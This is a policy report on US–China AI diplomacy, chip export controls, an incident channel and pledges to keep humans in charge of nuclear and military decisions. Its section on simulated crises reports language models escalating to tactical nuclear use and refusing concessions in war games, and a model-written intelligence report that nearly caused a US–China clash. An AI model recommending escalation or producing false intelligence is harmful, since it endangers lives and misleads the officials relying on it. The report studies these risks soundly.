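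### Why there was no second flight

In May 1977 the two countries agreed to study a joint flight of the American Space Shuttle and a Salyut station, tentatively planned for 1981. The idea made technical sense because the Shuttle could carry heavy loads and return to a station repeatedly, while Salyut could stay in orbit far longer than anything the Americans had. Working groups met in Moscow that November and planned further meetings for 1978.

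Those meetings never took place. Washington asked for a postponement while its agencies reviewed the project, according to Whelan's *Soviet Space Cooperation*, a study for the US Congress. Disputes over human rights had already strained relations, and America's growing ties with China strained them further. In September 1978, NASA announced that the talks had ended pending the review, according to *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023). After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the State Department advised dropping joint crewed flights, and work on them resumed only about a decade later.

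Plans for a second joint spaceflight had stalled more than a year before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which usually gets the blame. The cosmonaut Alexei Leonov also pointed to delays in building the Shuttle. A fixed date had helped the first flight, Apollo-Soyuz, but the second had none because the governments had agreed only to study it. Less conspicuous work did better, and in 1980 the head of NASA told senators that search-and-rescue cooperation would continue.

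### How the cases compare with each other and with AI

| | Smallpox | Apollo–Soyuz |
|---|---|---|
| Shared enemy or goal | A disease that killed about two million people a year in 1967 | A way for each country's craft to dock with the other's |
| Value to the rival's military | Low for the vaccine, high for the virus | Low, because Apollo was near retirement |
| Ease of checking | Easy: nearly every infected person without immunity showed symptoms | Easy: engineers could test whether the parts fitted |
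| Prestige | The WHO took credit that neither side would have given the other | The design and ceremonies treated the two sides as equals |
| Survival when relations worsened | Continued through the Vietnam War and conflicts in the Horn of Africa | Planned follow-up stalled in 1978 and ended after Afghanistan |

Neither the United States nor China wants an AI system that no one can control, just as neither superpower wanted smallpox to spread. But the superpowers hadn't created smallpox to get ahead of each other, and eradicating it didn't require them to slow down or change anything in the arms race. The danger from AI comes partly from the systems that the United States and China are racing to build, so a government may want to control the same systems it hopes will help it win.

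Military value is a bigger obstacle to sharing AI technology than it was in either Cold War case. NASA could lend a transceiver because it was obsolete and hard to manufacture. A government might also share old AI safety tests, but it couldn't count on them being hard to reproduce. A rival can copy software as soon as it receives it, and a skilled team may be able to reproduce a training method from a description alone.

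The docking ring is a better model for an AI incident channel. The United States and China could agree on what a warning contains, who receives it and how quickly they reply, while each keeps its own methods for detecting incidents. This arrangement would still be harder to check than a docking system or a smallpox case, because an AI incident might leave no sign outside one company's network. Engineers could join the two docking rings on the ground before the flight, and health workers could recognise smallpox by its rash.

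Prestige could cause trouble between the United States and China because their channel has no equivalent of the WHO to take the credit. Small differences in presentation needn't matter, though. The Americans called the joint mission Apollo–Soyuz and the Soviets called it Soyuz–Apollon, much as Washington and Beijing now use different names for their dialogue.

The 2026 arrangements came from summits, as the Apollo–Soyuz agreement did, which is a worse sign for their survival. The smallpox programme also needed approval from the top, but Manela argues that political leaders then paid it little attention and mid-level officials could get on with the work. AI is too important to both governments for that to happen easily. CSIS's *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today* recommends a US–China project on astronaut safety, limited to technology that China already has, which is a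 sensible way to handle technology transfer. But the article also suggests offering the cooperation as a sweetener in a trade deal. That would make the project depend on the wider relationship, and the same dependence ended the plans for a Shuttle–Salyut flight.

### Choosing the cases that worked

A search for examples of rivals who cooperated will find successes but can miss failed attempts. The smallpox study, the first in a CSIS and Brookings Institution series on past cooperation between rivals, reports that smallpox was the only success in seven attempts to eradicate a human disease. That figure is a poor guide to how often rivals manage to cooperate, because some campaigns failed for biological reasons. Malaria, for instance, spreads through mosquitoes, which became resistant to insecticide. The failed proposals for cooperation in space are more relevant. PRIO's *Carving out space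 for peace* recounts that President Kennedy invited the Soviet Union to explore the Moon jointly in 1963, and that the idea largely died with him. Shuttle–Salyut came to nothing even after a successful first joint flight.

Two successes are too few to show how likely cooperation is, but comparing the same proposal at different times is more informative. The case for eradicating smallpox was much the same in 1965 as in 1958, and the vaccine already existed. But by 1965 the malaria campaign was failing, and Johnson needed something positive to offset the Vietnam War. An AI proposal that one government ignores this year could also succeed later for reasons that have little to do with its merits, so it makes sense to have the technical work ready.

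The timing of cooperation in space is less encouraging. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission in 1963, while both countries were trying to get there first, and it never happened. The talks that led to Apollo–Soyuz began in 1970, after Americans had landed on the Moon. The United States and China are trying to cooperate on AI while each still thinks it could win, which is closer to the situation in 1963.

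## What have the United States and China agreed on AI while competing over it?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements limits what either country can build. Over the same years, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, sometimes loosening the rules and sometimes tightening them.

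| Period | Cooperation on safety | Competition on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | US restricts AI chip exports (October 2022) and closes a gap in the rules (October 2023) |
| 2024 | Geneva talks (May); Lima statement on nuclear weapons (November) | US adds limits on the memory that AI chips use (December) |
| 2025 | No official AI talks | US stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip (April), permits them again (July) and decides to allow the stronger H200 (December) |
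| January–August 2026 | Beijing summit agrees to start a dialogue (May) | US starts reviewing H200 licences case by case (January); White House memo accuses Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI (before the May summit) |
| September 2026 | First official AI talks since Geneva; Washington summit announces the dialogue and the incident channel | Trump resists new guardrails, citing American leadership |
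| November 2026 | Bessent describes the agenda (10th); Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen (19th) | US tightens limits on chips and rented computing (16th) |

### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the danger, but they set no rules. On the second day, the United States and a smaller group of friendly governments backed a plan to test new models before release, without China.

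President Biden and Xi met in California two weeks later and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each delegation explained its government's approach to the risks. American officials had said beforehand that they wouldn't negotiate over technology controls. The Chinese delegation protested against those controls anyway, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second session under Biden. The *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes the failure to a mismatch between technical experts and diplomats, but better-matched delegations would still have faced the chip dispute, which nobody in the room had the authority to settle.

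The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations. In 2024, each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. Both resolutions were non-binding and excluded military uses.

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the statement in its own account of the meeting. Biden left office two months later, and the official talks did not resume. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, writing from a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years after Geneva without an official dialogue.

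### The chip controls

The first major American rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that met two thresholds, one for how fast a chip calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second threshold mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so the company could sell it there legally. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange threshold, so the A800 needed a licence too. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculated much more slowly.

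The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing rules the next month.

Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and deprive Chinese chip makers of customers. Opponents reply that the chips will help train a rival's models. Sales of the H200 have so far had little chance to have either effect. Lawder and Chiacu reported that Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had placed few orders while China tried to build its own chips.

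Another American rule, issued in September 2025, caused far more trouble. It extended the Commerce Department's trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used to make magnets and electronics, and the two sides then negotiated. China promised to effectively eliminate those controls and to stop retaliating against American chip makers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States delayed enforcing its new rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. ABC News reported that the leaders extended their trade truce by two months at the September 2026 summit. That extension presumably carried the delay into January.

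Washington will therefore give up an export rule when Beijing can withhold something the United States badly needs. Neither government has announced a deal that traded chips for a safety promise.

The limits of 16 November 2026 dealt with a different weakness in the controls. A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip can rent time on one over the internet from a data centre in another country, and rules about where chips are shipped don't prevent this. According to Lawder and Chiacu, the Commerce Department's new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that this remote access "has been curtailed".

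The new limits came during a scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a woman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The scandal may explain the timing of the limits better than the summit does. Bessent said the matter did not come up when Trump met Xi.

The United States has previously issued chip limits within weeks of cooperative steps. The October 2023 rule came out 15 days before the Bletchley summit, and the limits on memory followed the Lima statement by 16 days. The timing may mean little, since officials take months to draft such rules and the leaders usually meet in the autumn. Still, the Chinese government has signed statements and attended summits while the controls were getting tighter, so it evidently hasn't made their removal a condition of talking about AI. It is harder to say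 whether it would share anything valuable under the same circumstances, because none of the agreements has called for that.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, Xiao writes. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists the hostile steps that preceded the visit, including a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" theft of American companies' best AI.

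Officials took four months to meet. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary would lead the talks, which would be the first since Trump's return to office to deal only with AI. But *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had announced that the two sides held the dialogue within the eighth round of their regular trade consultations.

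Putting AI in the trade talks helps because the trade teams meet often and have the attention of both presidents. But a breakdown over tariffs could now stop the AI talks too, a risk the Geneva talks didn't have. It also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as the chip dispute that soured the first attempt.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of their main meeting, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi told Trump that day that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that they should jointly prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language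 report from the Russian state outlet. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summed up the meeting as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. But Sputnik doesn't report Xi proposing a limit on either country's models, so Trump may have been less wrong about China's position than this contrast suggests.

The summit produced the dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that officials did not explain what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave AI two sentences in *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, judged that the visit had produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the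 Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contact might make the relationship more durable than the presidents' friendship could.

Bessent gave some details of the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two governments to compare notes on testing models before release and exchange best practices for keeping them subject to human judgment, and he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The reported agenda did not include open-weight models or models already in use, though Bessent complained ten days later that attackers were using dangerous Chinese models.

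### Did the November exchange take place?

The two governments had set one deadline, for their next exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House promising it "by" November and the Chinese State Council promising it "in" November. Bessent said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout, reproduced in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not mention a separate session between officials, and neither does Lawder and Chiacu's report of Bessent's comments afterwards. The leaders' conversation may have replaced one, or officials may have met quietly, as they did in September with little advance notice. No agenda, list of participants or result from a November session is public.

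### Where the two accounts differ

Some of what the two governments have reportedly agreed appears in only one side's account.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue and an incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| An agreement to call AI "super intelligence" | Yes | No, although Beijing "respects" the term |
| An exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent expects one | Absent from Xinhua's reports of both summits |
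| Human involvement in major military decisions | Yes, from Bessent | Absent from the Shenzhen readout |
| A call to keep AI in general under human control | Bessent uses similar words about the dialogue | Yes, from Xi |

The disagreement over what to call AI is mostly comic. Berkowitz reports that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). By November, the Chinese readout described Trump as asking for more cooperation on "super intelligence", but it still used "AI" in Xi's remarks.

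The White House also began using the new name when describing the race. When it published its September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), its website menu still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's top priorities. The same entry read "Lead the World in SI" above the fact sheet on the November trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026).

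The military pledge is a more serious case. Bessent described it on American television the day after the Shenzhen meeting as one of the trip's main achievements, but the Chinese readout contains nothing so specific. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control, which could refer equally to weapons or chatbots. Readouts are short and leave things out, so this doesn't prove that Bessent exaggerated. But after Lima an American official could cite Beijing's own words about nuclear weapons, while no comparable Chinese text supports the wider pledge of 2026.

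Trump and Xi also want different things from diplomacy on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration had likewise refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which China signed. Xi had argued for shared governance rules and technical standards in July 2026, EconoTimes adds, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism agreed by the two leaders.

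A dialogue between the two governments that sets no rules is about the only arrangement that fits both positions. Trump can take part without accepting regulation from anyone else. Xi can present it as a start on the coordination he keeps asking for. It also gives China standing as one of the two countries that matter, which a United Nations committee would not.

### What binds either government

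The only binding measures in this record are competitive. Under American export controls, a company that ships a controlled chip without a licence risks heavy fines, and the people responsible can go to prison. The controls bind companies, but the US government can change them at any time, as it did twice in four months with the H20. Washington has not promised that any chip China can buy today will still be on sale next year.

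The United States and China have not signed a treaty on AI with each other. Bletchley produced a declaration and Lima a statement, and the dialogue and the channel rest on matching announcements that either president could abandon without breaking any law. In September the two sides only promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, which isn't specific to AI, "as soon as possible", in Xinhua's words. The channel may not exist yet. More than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

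None of the AI agreements provides for inspections either. This matters little for a dialogue, because each government knows whether the other attended, but it matters more for the incident channel. A government that receives no warnings can't tell whether its rival had no accidents or didn't report them. Verifying the nuclear and military promises would require outsiders to know how a decision was made inside the other side's command system, which no government is going to show them.

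Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide what happens to the tariff truce. By then they could at least announce who will answer the channel on each side, which would not set either country back in the AI race.

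## Can rivals agree to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and military force?

The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent says that in November 2026 Trump and Xi extended the principle to major military action. Human control is probably the easiest safety issue to separate from the AI race, because neither government wants a machine to start a war for it. But a leader can make the final decision and still depend on AI for almost everything they know about an attack.

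### Four steps to a nuclear launch

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors and communications that a government uses to decide whether to fire its nuclear weapons and to carry out that decision. It works in four steps, and AI could be used in each.

| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter | Covered by the 2024 statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars pick up what may be a missile launch | Sorting sensor data and flagging launches | No |
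| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and who is behind it | Combining sensor data with intelligence to estimate how likely an attack is | No |
| Decision | A leader chooses whether and how to respond | Drafting options or recommending one | Yes, but AI may still advise |
| Transmission | Commanders send coded orders to the crews that fire the weapons | Routing orders through damaged networks, or sending them without a person | Unclear |

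The best-known false alarm of the Cold War shows why the steps before a launch decision matter. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was false and reported it as a malfunction. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and the Soviet leaders never had to decide whether to launch. A government could replace Petrov with software today without breaking the 2024 statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

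### What Biden and Xi affirmed

In a one-sentence statement, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which commits neither side to anything specific. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

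Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems, but the American text contains no such promise. Both militaries can use AI for warning, assessment and advice as much as they like.

The United States has promised more on its own than it has agreed with China. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. "Informing" should cover warning and assessment, and "executing" the transmission of orders. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for relevant weapons systems to stay under human control and for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility", though a commander who approves whatever a computer recommends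 still has that responsibility.

The familiar phrases for human control can mean different things. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" requires a person to select and authorise each target, while a human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in to stop an attack. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about what governments mean by such terms or where they stand. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

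### The pledge of November 2026

Bessent's account of the newer pledge changed within one television interview quoted by Lawder and Chiacu. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He also said SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

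These promises are different. Suppose a general orders an offensive, and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets for a week. This would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human launched the operation, but violate his first, because no human took part in any of the decisions to fire. It is also unclear how large an action must be to count as "major", or whether a cyberattack on a power grid would qualify.

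Beijing's readout of the meeting left out the pledge, and no Chinese official appears to have confirmed it separately. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

### Why the subject is easy to separate from the race

Bessent said that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", which is mostly right for nuclear weapons. A president who lets a computer decide on nuclear war gives up the most important power of the office for very little in return. Keeping humans in charge therefore makes sense whatever the rival does, whereas a state that sends accident warnings is worse off if the other side stays silent. The promise also gives away no technology, and each government gains from the other's caution because a Chinese computer error could destroy American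 cities and an American error could destroy Chinese ones.

One military reason to want less human control is that a threat to retaliate is more believable if the enemy thinks nobody can call it off. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work which found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want an automatic response, and keeping to the 2024 statement would then mean giving that up.

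Agreeing on conventional weapons is harder, because armies want drones that can keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio link. If Bessent's first version were the real agreement, both militaries would have to give up this capability. The word "major" lets them keep it, but also leaves most of the autonomous weapons that armies are likely to use outside the agreement.

An agreement that requires so little of either side may not change much. Its main value is that each side can worry less about the other letting computers control its weapons, and that officials who oppose such automation can cite their own president's promise.

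### Advice and speed

A person with the final say may still defer to a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, attributes the error to the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system, which it says identified the airliner as a fighter. The US Navy's investigation put more of the blame on the crew, who reported that the aircraft was descending towards them when the ship's data showed it climbing. On either account, humans were in the loop and had only a few minutes to decide.

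AI could make this problem worse by producing advice that looks complete and confident. Experts, including former military officials, have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems and lead to hasty launch decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A leader who relied on advice based on such data would still have full control of the decision but would be acting on false information.

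The time a leader has to decide matters as much as the quality of the advice. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby, so a leader may have only minutes to respond. In a hypothetical example, an officer with ten minutes to check each alarm from an AI warning system might catch 90 percent of the false ones, while an officer with two minutes might catch 50 percent. Five times as many false alarms would then reach the leader as reports of real attacks. Both arrangements would keep a human in control, as the 2024 statement requires.

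AI could also give leaders more time to think. If software cut the assessment from six minutes to two, they would gain four minutes. But a rival with faster missiles can take those minutes away, and planners who fear losing their own missiles on the ground may use the time to launch sooner. This is the main way competition could undermine the pledge without either side breaking it.

### Language models in simulated crises

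Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both players moved at the same time each turn. Each announced what it intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player.

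Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent, and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the program's accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. Payne also reports mutual nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games, but this includes alerts and threats, so it doesn't measure how often the weapons were used. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

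Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. The sample is also small, at 21 games.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and simpler test. Experts at CSIS wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises that might escalate to nuclear war. The team varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, then ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times on eight American and Chinese models. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

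Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers to the crisis scenarios. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

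Part of the gap between 2 percent and 86 percent comes from how nuclear use was counted. Payne counted any game in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use in each turn would use a nuclear weapon at least once in about 28 percent of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which models faced an opponent who was also escalating and somebody had to win.

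The most useful result for a pledge about human control is that the models' answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs of a crisis prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations to the same prompt. An adviser who asked once could not tell which kind of answer was typical. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

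These experiments do not show how often AI advice would push a real government towards nuclear war. Real command systems have trained officers, secret data and established procedures, and a military would configure its models differently. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer the same questions, so their results do not show whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent. The multiple-choice format also hid some moderate answers. When the team let models reject the listed options in a sample of the arms control scenarios, 14 of 24 responses rejected them and proposed conditional cooperation instead. The leading laboratories have also released newer models since both experiments. The experiments do establish that we can infer little about the outcome from the fact that a human made the decision if one of these models wrote the list of options.

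### Checking a promise about procedures

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer in a bunker is reading the raw radar data or only a computer's summary. Inspectors inside the bunker could check, but the operators could change the software or its settings the next day. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, acknowledges that limits on AI are hard to verify and recommends that states also manage the risk by imposing limits on themselves.

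Verification matters less for the decision to launch, because neither side has much reason to cheat. It would matter more for a promise about warning and assessment, which a government might gradually automate to save time without thinking it was breaking an agreement.

Publishing the rules would be a modest substitute. The UN General Assembly, in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system and urged nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution and China abstained, although all five accept human control in some form in their own statements.

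### Russia and the Geneva talks

Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China and has joined neither US–China pledge. Its position is closer to the US and Chinese positions than its votes suggest. In a 2026 report on its treaty obligations, Russia said that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association. But it opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them.

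The nuclear pledge is still worth having without Russia, because whatever Russia does, Americans are safer if China is careful. But the pledge is less secure without Russia. If American planners came to believe that Russia was automating its launch decisions, they would feel pressure to speed up their own, and China would have to respond to that change.

Autonomous weapons need a wider agreement because many armies can build or buy them. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to develop new rules for these weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

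In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. At around two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the plan was to "elaborate" an instrument instead, and the prohibitions were gone. It is still unclear whether the result will bind anyone, and any one country can block it.

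The United States was therefore resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in the same week that Bessent announced the pledge. The two positions are compatible only if the pledge does not cover most of these weapons. Washington and Beijing could settle what it covers by agreeing on a written definition of "major military action", which they can do without Russia's consent. The pledge would still not restrict Russian drones, or drones that either country had sold to others.

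## How would rivals warn each other of an AI accident?

If a government's AI system does damage in a rival's country, the government needs to tell the rival quickly that it didn't order an attack, and to help stop the system. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for such warnings, but they haven't said publicly who will answer it, what counts as an incident, or what either side must do after a warning.

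Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, a few days before the summit, and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal covered AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The announcements after the summit dropped that condition and referred only to "incidents".

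China has said less about the channel's purpose. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave it one sentence. In November, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on Bessent's speech, mentioned the dialogue but not the channel. That may just be for brevity. Still, the idea that each government would promptly report serious incidents involving its own models comes from Bessent, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it.

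It's also unclear which officials would handle a warning. The US Treasury led the 2026 talks, but the White House's National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side at Geneva in 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while the United States has no single equivalent, according to Baptista and Chen's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If a private company's AI agent cut the power to an air base, officials might lose time choosing between this channel and the two militaries' hotline.

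### Five earlier agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union built several warning systems during the Cold War, and after the Chernobyl disaster a wider group of countries added one for nuclear accidents.

| Agreement | Trigger | Contact point | Message | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | An emergency, as either leader judges it | Terminals in Washington and Moscow | Free text | Keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to the leader |
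| Nuclear accidents agreement (1971) | An unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon, or strange signals on a missile warning system, if either could lead to nuclear war | The hotline, if urgent | No set form | Notify immediately and try to make the weapon harmless |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | A collision or other damaging incident between the two navies | Naval attachés in each capital | Details of the incident | Exchange information and review the agreement every year |
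| Early notification convention (1986) | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could endanger another country | National contact points and the International Atomic Energy Agency, at all hours | Time, place and nature, then cause and forecast | Notify at once, send updates and answer questions |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Missile launches and other events listed in treaties | A dedicated centre in each capital, at all hours | Short, standard forms | Send whatever the treaties require |

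The hotline carried text because the two governments feared that leaders might mishear or misinterpret each other over a voice line. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. The Soviets could see the aircraft but not why they were flying. An AI channel would have to provide similar explanations.

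The 1971 agreement put a duty to warn on the country that notices something odd as well as on the one that causes it. AI makes the duty on the country that notices more important. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN report described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). China couldn't have warned anyone, because the mistake was in an American report. A channel used only to admit one's own mistakes would not have helped, but one that also let the two countries question each other might have.

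The navies that signed the 1972 agreement dealt with each other directly, so the people discussing a collision understood ships. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in AI, where companies and universities know the most about frontier models but governments have the power to manage a crisis. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 for almost three days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. A convention on nuclear accidents adopted that September requires a country to report an accident that may send radiation across a border, even if nobody knows the cause. The country can give an assumed cause and correct it later. But reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and governments would probably want a similar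 exception for military AI.

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) says the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the usual model for the new channel. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the short forms would make both governments work out technical and organisational questions in advance. The centres are a weak model in one respect, because they report what governments do with their own missiles, while a government may first have to learn about an AI incident from a company.

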